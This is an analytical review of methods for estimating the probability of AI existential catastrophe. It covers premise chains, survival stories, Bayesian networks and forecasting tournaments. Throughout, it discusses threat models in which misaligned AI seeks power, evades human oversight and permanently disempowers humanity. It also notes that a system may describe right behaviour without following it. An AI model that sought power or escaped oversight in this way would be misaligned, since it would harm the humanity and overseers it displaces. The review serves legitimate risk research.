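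He would have preferred to ask only whether people will build superintelligence and whether things will be fine if they do. The numbers in the review imply about a 97% chance that things will be fine. Harms wrote that anyone who puts the risk below 5% once superintelligence exists is overconfident or uninformed. A similar check had led Carlsmith to abandon his 5% estimate.

Harms split the near-miss stage into five steps that must all happen for a near miss to save humanity: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Bentham's Bulldog had remarked that five steps with an 80% chance each have about a one in three chance of all happening. Harms quoted this back at him and called his 60% estimate for the stage "insanely overconfident".

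The reply was neat but relied on the kind of multiplication that Harms was criticising. People who had just defeated a dangerous AI would probably be much more willing to ban it, so the later steps should have higher probabilities than the earlier ones. If each step had a 90% chance, the product would be 59%, almost exactly what Bentham's Bulldog gave. Harms's argument about governments was stronger. He expected them to react to something like an AI-made bioweapon by closing down civilian research and then spending heavily on their own projects as they raced one another to control the technology, in which case a near miss could make things worse.

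### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
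- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

The estimated risk comes from multiplying the probabilities that each of the four ways of surviving fails, assuming the earlier ones have failed. The table shows what several imaginary people would conclude. Its middle columns give the percentage chance that each way of surviving works if the earlier ones fail.

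| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Moderate optimist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6.25 |
| Alignment fan | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 21.6 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 47.9 |
| Pessimist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 65.6 |

These totals are correct, but the preprint makes two mistakes elsewhere. It reports a risk of roughly 24% to 81% for a hesitant pessimist who gives each way of surviving between 5% and 25%. The lower end should be about 32%, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316. The preprint also says that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their estimates of the chance of destruction. Their estimates of the chance of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by less than a factor of three.

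Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's view and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who is 80% confident that AI will stop short of extreme power, for technical or political reasons, must still be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work if AI does become that powerful, or the total risk will not be under 5%. Cappelen and colleagues think each way of surviving faces serious obstacles, so people who dismiss the danger ought to explain which one they expect to work.

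*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (Vredenburgh, 2025) describes this as a reversal of the usual debate, which assumes that humanity will survive and asks what might go wrong. The reversal may change people's intuitions, but catastrophe still requires all four ways of surviving to fail. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is what Soares's formula gives for four stages with a probability of one half each. In Soares's own illustration, however, humanity needed several things at once.

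Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight depends heavily on time. They consider the next few thousand years and argue that even small risks add up over that period. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would give humanity only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. Harms uses the same year-by-year calculation, but Cappelen and colleagues intend it as a serious argument.

The conclusion depends heavily on whether the annual risk falls. If it started at 1% and shrank by a tenth every year, the total risk would stay below 10% however long humanity lasted. AI systems might lower the risk this way by helping people make later systems safer. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they could do so reliably enough, because each new capability could open a period in which danger outpaces safety. They may be right, but this is a prediction about thousands of years of technology, and much of their pessimism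 about oversight depends on it.

### A lower limit and an upper limit

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published the paper with several commentaries. In one, *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) points out that the two methods tend to err in opposite directions. Adding up routes to catastrophe underestimates the risk if you miss some routes, while listing ways to survive overestimates it if you miss some ways, because you count futures in which people survive as catastrophes. He therefore recommends using the first method for a lower limit on the risk and the second for an upper limit.

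His example of a missing way to survive is a world with many superhuman AI systems, most or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it, even without human oversight. Adding an "other" category wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate its probability without some idea of what is in it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted in their reply that their method gives an upper limit on the risk, and were happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth way to survive. But they doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. They compared their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing what might keep the friend away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. You could miss something, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list.

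People have seen many friends miss parties but have never seen a civilisation survive superintelligence, so the comparison is a little generous. The effect of an omission is still easy to calculate. If a fifth way to survive had a 10% chance of working after the other four failed, it would cut the estimated risk by a tenth, taking the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25% to 5.6%. It would need a 50% chance to halve the risk. Dung's scenario probably has a lower chance than that, because AI systems that hold one another in check could still take power away from people, as Carlsmith had argued in his reply to Aschenbrenner.

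Dung also suggests checking the two limits against each other. If someone accepts Carlsmith's 5.1% for takeover and adds the 8% that Bentham's Bulldog gave to misuse, their lower limit is about 13%. If they also give each of the four ways to survive a 50% chance, their upper limit is 6.25%. A lower limit can't be above an upper limit, so at least one of their estimates must be wrong. The test doesn't identify which, and passing it doesn't prove that either limit is right. For example, someone who overestimates the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises can get a "lower limit" higher than the true risk.

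The limits also have to refer to the same event, and the published ones don't. Carlsmith's chain stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead. They count three outcomes as failures to survive: extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. If AI systems ruled politically but left people a good deal of personal freedom, Cappelen and colleagues would count that as survival, while Carlsmith would usually count it as a catastrophe.

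## Replacing single numbers with ranges and networks

Dung's two limits put a range around the final probability. Other writers have put ranges around the individual premises, because a single number doesn't show how unsure someone is. A person might give a premise 50% because they think it's a toss-up, or because they suspect it's either very likely or very unlikely but don't know which.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two premises to be true, and you think each has a true chance of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. (The "true chance" here is the probability you would give after learning some fact that you don't yet know.) If the two chances are independent, there are four equally likely combinations:

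| Chance of first premise | Chance of second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean of the four products is 25%, the same as giving each premise 50% and multiplying. The median is only 9%, because one low chance makes a product small even when the other chance is high.

If you have to act on one number, it should be the 25%. Over many pairs of premises like these, both would turn out true about a quarter of the time. A bet that pays you $80 if both are true and costs you $20 otherwise would earn you $5 on average. Someone who used the median would expect to lose $11 and would turn the bet down.

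Now suppose the two chances always move together, so that both are 10% or both are 90%. The product is then either 1% or 81%, and the mean rises to 41%. The general formula is:

mean of (x × y) = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is 0.16, and 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.16 = 0.41.

Those extra 16 points come from the same updating as in the example of the candidate who might be a passing fad or a strong contender. Once the first premise comes true, your probability for the second should rise from 50% to 82%, and the chain rule gives 0.50 × 0.82 = 41%. If you condition the second premise on the first correctly, you have already included the covariance.

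### How Bates got 1.6%

Alex Bates, a health economist who posted as Froolow, replaced the single numbers in Carlsmith's argument with ranges in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He wrote it in 2022 for an FTX Future Fund essay contest seeking arguments that might change the fund's mind about AI. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI is invented, and said that a figure as low as 3% would lead to a major change in its plans.

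Bates surveyed readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and got 42 responses, 14 of them from people who considered themselves at least marginally expert. His questions had no 2070 deadline and assumed that AGI would be invented. He also added a premise that nobody would deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task, so that the total would cover only out-of-control AI.

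| Premise, if AGI is invented | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
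| *Product* | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| *Direct estimate* | 23.2% | 39.1% |

He then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each forecast, he drew a random respondent's answer to each premise separately and multiplied the six answers together, so a forecast might combine one person's view of alignment with someone else's view of disempowerment. About half of the forecasts gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

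Bates's 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds in these forecasts. To calculate it, you convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply all the odds together, take the 5,000th root and convert the result back into a probability. Very low forecasts strongly affect this average. Lowering one forecast from 1% to 0.01% reduces the average about as much as lowering one from 50% to 1%, although the first change would hardly affect an ordinary mean. In the two-premise example, this method gives 12.5% instead of 25%.

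The ordinary mean of Bates's 5,000 forecasts is about 9.7%, six times his headline figure.

Bates attributed the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to taking uncertainty into account. But the averages that multiply to 18.7% were also geometric means of odds, which were higher than the ordinary means for these answers. When a reader asked him to use ordinary means for the premises, they multiplied to 9.7%, almost exactly the ordinary mean of the simulated forecasts. So with ordinary means throughout, adding the ranges barely changes the result. This follows from the formula above, because picking each answer separately makes the covariances roughly zero.

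### Why it worked for aliens

Bates took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when there seem to be so many places for them to arise. People estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several very uncertain factors. Sandberg and his co-authors showed that the average number could be large even if there was a good chance that none existed.

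Bates quotes an illustration by Scott Alexander in which God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads, and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, explain why the Fermi argument doesn't carry over to AI. Wider ranges can make an empty galaxy more likely because they can put more of the distribution for the number of civilisations below one. Carlsmith wanted the probability of a single event, and if you are unsure of that probability, you should use the mean, so a low median doesn't make the event less likely.

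One reader made the same objection to Bates using an example with two coins. A fair coin flip decides whether a second coin has a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads. Before the first flip, the chance that the second coin lands heads is simply 50%.

Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds, and that people could reasonably argue for the ordinary mean. His choice has some support, since comparisons of ways to combine forecasts have found that the geometric mean of odds often does better than the ordinary mean or the median. But those comparisons used forecasts that people had made, while Bates was combining thousands of mixtures that nobody had put forward.

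### What the range is good for

Bates cared more about the range than about the 1.6%. He compared AI risk to a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells you that an electrician called Smith wired some houses in the area badly. If Smith wired yours, the chance is 50% a year, and if he didn't, it's 1%. (An average of 10% implies about an 18% chance that he did.) The average hasn't changed, but you now know to find out whether Smith wired your house. If he did, it makes sense to rewire or sell the house, and if he didn't, you can mostly stop worrying.

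Bates thought AI funders were in a similar position. If the risk is very high, it may be worth giving up much of AI's economic benefit to reduce it, and if it's low, lighter precautions might be enough. He therefore wanted funders to spend more on finding out how high the risk is.

Ranges can also suggest which premise most needs research, which multiplication alone doesn't show. Nearly all of Bates's respondents expected strong incentives to build AGI, so further research on that premise would probably change little. They disagreed much more about disempowerment, which Bates considered the most useful premise to study. He thought it explained almost all of the difference between the experts' product and the full group's. The table suggests that it explains a little over half. Replacing the full group's estimate for disempowerment with the experts' 75.9% raises the group's product from 18.7%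 to 24.9%, but the experts' product is 29.6%.

Bates makes a good argument for studying the range, but his survey gives it limited support. He asked for one number per premise, so he measured how much respondents disagreed with one another, not how unsure each respondent was. If half of them say 1% and half say 99%, they may disagree about a fact that researchers could discover, as with the wiring. They may also have the same facts and weigh them differently, in which case there may be no further fact that would settle the disagreement.

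The result also depended heavily on a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each premise, it rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### What happens when you mix people's answers

Picking each answer from a random respondent also removes any connection between one person's answers. A reader of Bates's essay imagined two forecasters, one who gives all six premises 10% and one who gives them all 99%. Their answers multiply to one in a million and about 94%, so the ordinary mean is 47%. Mixing their answers as Bates did lowers that mean to about 2.6%, though neither forecaster's answers have changed.

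The effect was smaller in the survey but still large. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the ordinary mean was 17.3%, compared with 9.7% for the mixed forecasts. Missing answers may account for a little of the gap. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates accepted that mixing the answers might have lowered his result considerably, but didn't think this mattered much when people's estimates differed by factors of ten or more.

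It matters for anyone who uses the mean. At 17.3%, Bates's respondents were slightly more worried than the fund he was trying to reassure.

Mixing is an improvement if the connections come from some people being gloomy about everything, but a mistake if they come from a good reason, such as expecting AI to be extremely capable. As with Carlsmith's reviewers, the numbers don't show which explanation is right.

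### Drawing the shared causes

A Bayesian network represents these connections directly. It is a diagram in which arrows join uncertain variables, and each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it.

The two-premise example becomes a network if you add a shared cause, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If the jump has a 50% chance, and each premise has a 90% chance with it and a 10% chance without it, the software calculates the 41% chance that both premises are true. You no longer have to imagine that the first premise has come true and guess how far to raise the probability of the second, a step that Yudkowsky and Kaufman both found hard. But you do have to think of the shared cause and decide how strongly it affects each premise.

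A network can also give a probability of catastrophe for futures in which one of Carlsmith's premises is false.

People were drawing diagrams of this kind for AI risk well before Carlsmith's report. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees, which engineers draw to show what combinations of failures lead to an accident. It argued that such diagrams could help people communicate and choose precautions even with no numbers in them.

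The largest later attempt is the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR. It expanded a 2019 map by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers many questions that Carlsmith's premises leave in the background:

- what analogies such as human evolution suggest about machine intelligence
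- which technologies might lead to AI at or above human level
- whether its abilities will improve gradually or in sudden jumps
- whether training will produce systems that pursue objectives of their own
- how much different kinds of safety research would help
- whether control would be lost to one dominant system or more gradually

A single answer can affect several parts of the map. For example, whether advanced AI acts as an agent affects whether it would try to improve itself or design a successor. That affects how fast its abilities might grow, which affects the chance of catastrophe. Each arrow shows that one answer should change your estimate of another, but some arrows don't represent causes.

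The project planned to collect probabilities from experts and let users replace them with their own. The software would then sample from these estimates many times and report, for example, how likely a particular catastrophe was or how much a line of safety research might reduce the risk. Most of this was still only planned when the project introduced the map in 2021. The 2022 report describes an initial version that can accept probabilities.

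### A calculator without the shared causes

In August 2023, Martin and colleagues released an interactive model as part of MTAIR. It runs in a web browser and has about 150 components, but its main calculation still multiplies Carlsmith's six premises. Users can change:

- the probability of each premise
- which of Carlsmith's reviewers to include, and how much weight to give each one
- how wide a range to put around each probability
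- how much weight to give more general arguments, compared with Carlsmith's premises

The general arguments place AI risk in a wider category and draw on how claims in that category have fared. One compares AI to a new species that could displace us. Three others are based on the track records of doom predictions, long-range futurism and forecasts about transformative technologies. A fifth concerns how plausible it is that this century is the most important in history. Users have to turn each argument into a number between 0 and 1, which seems at least as hard as estimating the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises.

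The model shows the probability after each premise and a final figure combining all the user's inputs. It can also graph how much the result varies with the reviewers' answers.

Martin and colleagues started with Carlsmith's probabilities and widened the range around each one. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely changed. They concluded that being less sure of your beliefs doesn't make the world safer.

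They also pointed out that the effect reverses if survival requires several things to go right. If the two premises in the earlier table were requirements for survival, the median chance of survival would be 9%. The median risk would then be 91%, although the mean risk would be 75%. Someone who reports medians can therefore make wider uncertainty look reassuring or alarming, depending on which outcome they break into steps.

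The mean stayed level because the model treats the uncertainties about the six premises as independent, which Martin and colleagues said they probably aren't. MTAIR's map includes shared causes, but the project's calculator doesn't use them to connect Carlsmith's premises. Widening the ranges in the calculator will therefore never raise the mean as it rose from 25% to 41%.

Sammy Martin reported a related problem in a comment under *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Participants in a workshop on the calculator thought the alignment premise combined very different futures. Even if alignment is hard, some careful developers could manage it, and their systems might help defend against misaligned ones. To estimate the later premises, you have to average over futures with and without such defenders. Several participants wanted to split the premise into the chance that somebody builds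 misaligned systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. They also recommended giving the general arguments as much weight as Carlsmith's premises, which was more than the default setting gave them.

### Getting a language model to build the network

Building a network by hand takes a lot of work, partly because the number of probabilities to estimate grows quickly. A true-or-false variable that depends on three other true-or-false variables needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of their values, and one that depends on five needs 32.

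*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a thesis, presents AMTAIR, a system meant to reduce this work from weeks to minutes. A language model reads a written argument and lists its claims and how they depend on one another. A person can check this structure before the language model rereads the text to extract probabilities. Other software then builds the network and displays it as an interactive diagram. Meyer demonstrated the system on Carlsmith's report, among other examples, but described the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary.

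The probabilities are the weak point. In a practice example in the chapter on *AMTAIR*, the system turns the statement that people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains into a probability of about 1% that the sprinkler is on. Many people would take "usually" to allow for 10% or 20%. When an argument gives no probability, the system uses the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming as little as possible. For a true-or-false claim with no other information, that gives 50%. Meyer calls these estimates conservative, but a chain of them would produce the low totals that Soares warned about.

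In the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, Meyer proposes several ways to deal with correlations. Users could add a variable for a suspected common cause, such as the culture of AI research, which might affect both progress in capabilities and investment in safety. If they don't know how strong a connection is, they could calculate the result under several assumptions and report the range. This would improve on both Bates's simulation and the 2023 calculator. In the two-premise example, the mean would range from 9%, if one chance is always high when the other is low, to 41%.

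Recent work has also moved towards narrower risks and borrowed more from engineering. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends that future work use Bayesian networks to handle overlapping routes to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) models sequences of causal steps from a hazard to a harm, much like Carlsmith's chain. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) applies networks to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Users can vary one starting probability at a time to see which matters most, or assume a development has happened and see how the risk changes.

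These are advantages over a list of six numbers. If you vary an input over its whole plausible range and the result hardly changes, you can stop arguing about that input. But a model can only show how sensitive the result is to the variables and arrows it includes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, reports that people dispute both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the main numbers in them, and that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative.

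More detail may not make the final estimate more accurate either. In a comment under *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader guessed that asking cybersecurity experts about the final outcome would give better estimates of AI-enabled cyber risk than modelling the steps. Those experts have seen many attacks, but nobody has seen an AI takeover, so a direct estimate of takeover would have less experience behind it, as would every number in the network. In the two-premise example, adding a sudden jump in capabilities raised the risk from 25% to 41%, but someone still had to supply the 50% for the jump, and the 90% and 10% for what would follow.

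## Whether the numbers are arbitrary

Whatever the method for combining the probabilities, someone has to come up with them first. Carlsmith called his own "unstable, subjective" and asked readers to hold them "very lightly". Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think governments shouldn't rely on numbers like these at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that no data or theory supports the estimates, that they vary by orders of magnitude, and that nobody can measure forecasters' skill at making them.

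They don't mind people forecasting AI catastrophe as academic work. They object to governments using the forecasts, because a government that restricts what people may do owes those people an explanation, and a number alone is not an explanation.

### Estimates without data or theory

An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Scientists can even estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from those how much rarer large ones are. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. People have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these helps much in estimating how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

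Data on AI itself has a similar problem. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But people who fear extinction are worried about future systems, not current ones.

A more mathematical model doesn't remove the guesswork either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) combines scenarios of AI catastrophe with economic growth, but its probabilities of catastrophe are "rough numerical guesses", chosen to fit what experts have said.

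Carlsmith has a theory of why AI systems would seek power, but Thorstad argues that it is missing several steps. Even if power would help an AI system reach its goals, the system might not pursue it, or might stop before humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

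Thorstad also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is decent evidence against stories in which an advanced AI takes a badly worded instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about how an agent will behave during a long task, because a system can describe the right behaviour without following it.

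The lack of data is a bigger problem for some of Carlsmith's premises than for others. For timelines, he could draw on surveys, Cotra's model and the forecasting site Metaculus, whose median forecast in April 2021 put the first AGI in 2038. Narayanan and Kapoor consider models like Cotra's much shakier than asteroid physics, because these models assume that AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. But people can compare such a model with actual progress and correct it. For disempowerment, Carlsmith had arguments and analogies but no comparable model.

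### Four months of argument

Some researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99% and others at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. If unfamiliarity caused the disagreement, estimates should converge once people have heard one another's arguments.

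In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made individual forecasts about threats to humanity, then revised them while working in teams. They could win prizes for persuasive explanations. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so they rewarded participants for predicting what others would say, a method called reciprocal scoring.

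Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give the median answers about AI. There were 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
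| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', but individuals differed far more. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a probability near zero, a difference of at least a hundredfold.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, and suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when an outcome is unlikely to prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

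Two participants criticized the tournament itself in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One recalled waiting so long for feedback that they had forgotten their own reasoning by the time it arrived. The other doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

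The institute's later study of 22 people makes lack of effort a less likely explanation. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the typical worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But the worried group's median estimate fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' hardly changed.

The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including very low human well-being. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Forecasting Research Institute researchers concluded that some of the disagreement was about timing. A deadline such as Carlsmith's 2070 can therefore make two people's views on where AI will eventually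 lead look further apart than they are.

Another finding makes it harder to take the numbers seriously. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but a critic replied that the effect could be a thousand times weaker and still matter a great deal.

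Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so their answers may partly reflect a general view of how dangerous the world is. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, said on 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

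Breaking the argument into premises may avoid some of this trouble. Carlsmith gave each of his premises a probability of at least 40%, and people have more practice with probabilities of that size than with one in a million. The total becomes small only when they are multiplied. But this helps only if the right probabilities are that large, which Thorstad disputes.

### Judging forecasters by their record

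Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if nobody can justify an estimate for a rare event, we can't rely instead on people who have forecast other things well. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so can greatly exaggerate the chance of rarer events. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, you would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

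This is a good argument against relying on someone's record to choose between 1% and one in a million, but it is less damaging to an estimate like Carlsmith's. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters whose true chance is 1%. They should expect about five disasters, but there is a 91% chance that at most one will happen. If 10% were right, the chance of so few would be about 3%, so fifty forecasts would usually be enough to expose an error that large. However, it would be hard to find 50 disasters similar enough to an AI takeover for the results to be relevant.

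We also don't know whether forecasters who do well on short-range questions also do well on long-range ones. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review that found no good data on this.

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

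| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. But all four measure much the same thing, since a forecaster who underestimated how fast language models would improve would probably get all of them wrong. Across all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had expected too much progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than they would have by simply assuming that nothing would change.

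The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress is a reason to discount their timelines, but it can't explain most of their optimism about extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median was a sixth of the experts'.

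The institute also found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on long-range risk, so the record so far doesn't favour deferring to either group about catastrophe. People who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower risks. The top fifth of experts on that measure gave a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all experts. But reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict other people's opinions, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, with whom they may already have discussed such questions.

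### What rough numbers are good for

Carlsmith's main defence of his numbers was that they were more informative than a phrase like "significant risk". Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people interpret the same number in very different ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for estimates about a thousand times lower. But this example supports Carlsmith, because without the 15%, anyone who heard Khan call herself an optimist would have misunderstood how dangerous she thought AI was. So giving a number can make a belief clear, even if little evidence supports the belief.

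Numbers on separate premises also show where people disagree. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report expected alignment to be hard but thought people would recover from a disaster. We know this from their numbers on his premises, and couldn't have learned it from the tournament's single figure for extinction.

But some disagreements don't fit into any premise. In the study of 22 people, the sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, whatever the steps were. A commenter pointed out that the worried side may have no choice but to argue this way, because they predict a break with the past and have to explain why it would happen, while people who expect continuity can simply cite the past. That is a fair explanation of why the argument is long, but long arguments about the future still often turn out to be wrong.

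The reply that decisions require some estimate is also partly right, though needing an estimate doesn't make the available ones more reliable. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and you would accept it for a cut of at least 0.1 percentage points. Then the precaution is worth taking if the risk is at least 1%. Your decision would be the same at 5% and 10% but different at 0.4%, and the experts and superforecasters disagree about which side of 1% the risk falls on.

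*The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much risk a well-meaning planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. Governments can use the result to see which estimates would change their decision. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use methods for handling uncertainty that don't depend on probabilities.

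Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. One reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. The reader also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor say these restrictions would probably increase existential risk. That is a forecast about a subject on which they consider forecasts unreliable. They could drop the forecast and rely on their principle that those who want to limit people's freedom have to justify doing so. But that principle is political and doesn't make the risk any smaller.

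A second reader raised a problem that affects both sides. The chance of catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it. Someone might give a low estimate because they expect strong precautions, but if a government relaxed its precautions in response, the estimate would be too low. You can calculate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody will intervene. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful, so it isn't clear what "no precautions" would mean for AI.

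Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman defended putting probabilities on unique events, partly because they let others see who has been right about AI progress. The accuracy check supports this for AI progress. But it also found that being right about the near future did little to predict a person's views on extinction, so track records don't yet help in judging the disputed estimates.

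### Looking for questions with earlier answers

One way to extend this approach is to find early events that should change people's estimates of the long-term risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which events would change that estimate. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their estimate of extinction if it did or didn't happen.

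The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much someone expects an answer to change their mind. Suppose you put the risk at 2%, and a warning event with a 10% chance would raise your estimate to 11%. If the event doesn't happen, your estimate has to fall to 1%, because 0.10 × 11% + 0.90 × 1% = 2%. A question about an event that would convince you completely has little value if you are almost sure the event won't happen.

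The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. On average, the superforecasters expected the answer to remove about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction. The expected reduction was about 3.6% for a question about whether AI systems would take basic powers away from many people in some country by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of its population for more than a year. It was 0.14% for a popular question on a forecasting site about when machines will match human intelligence.

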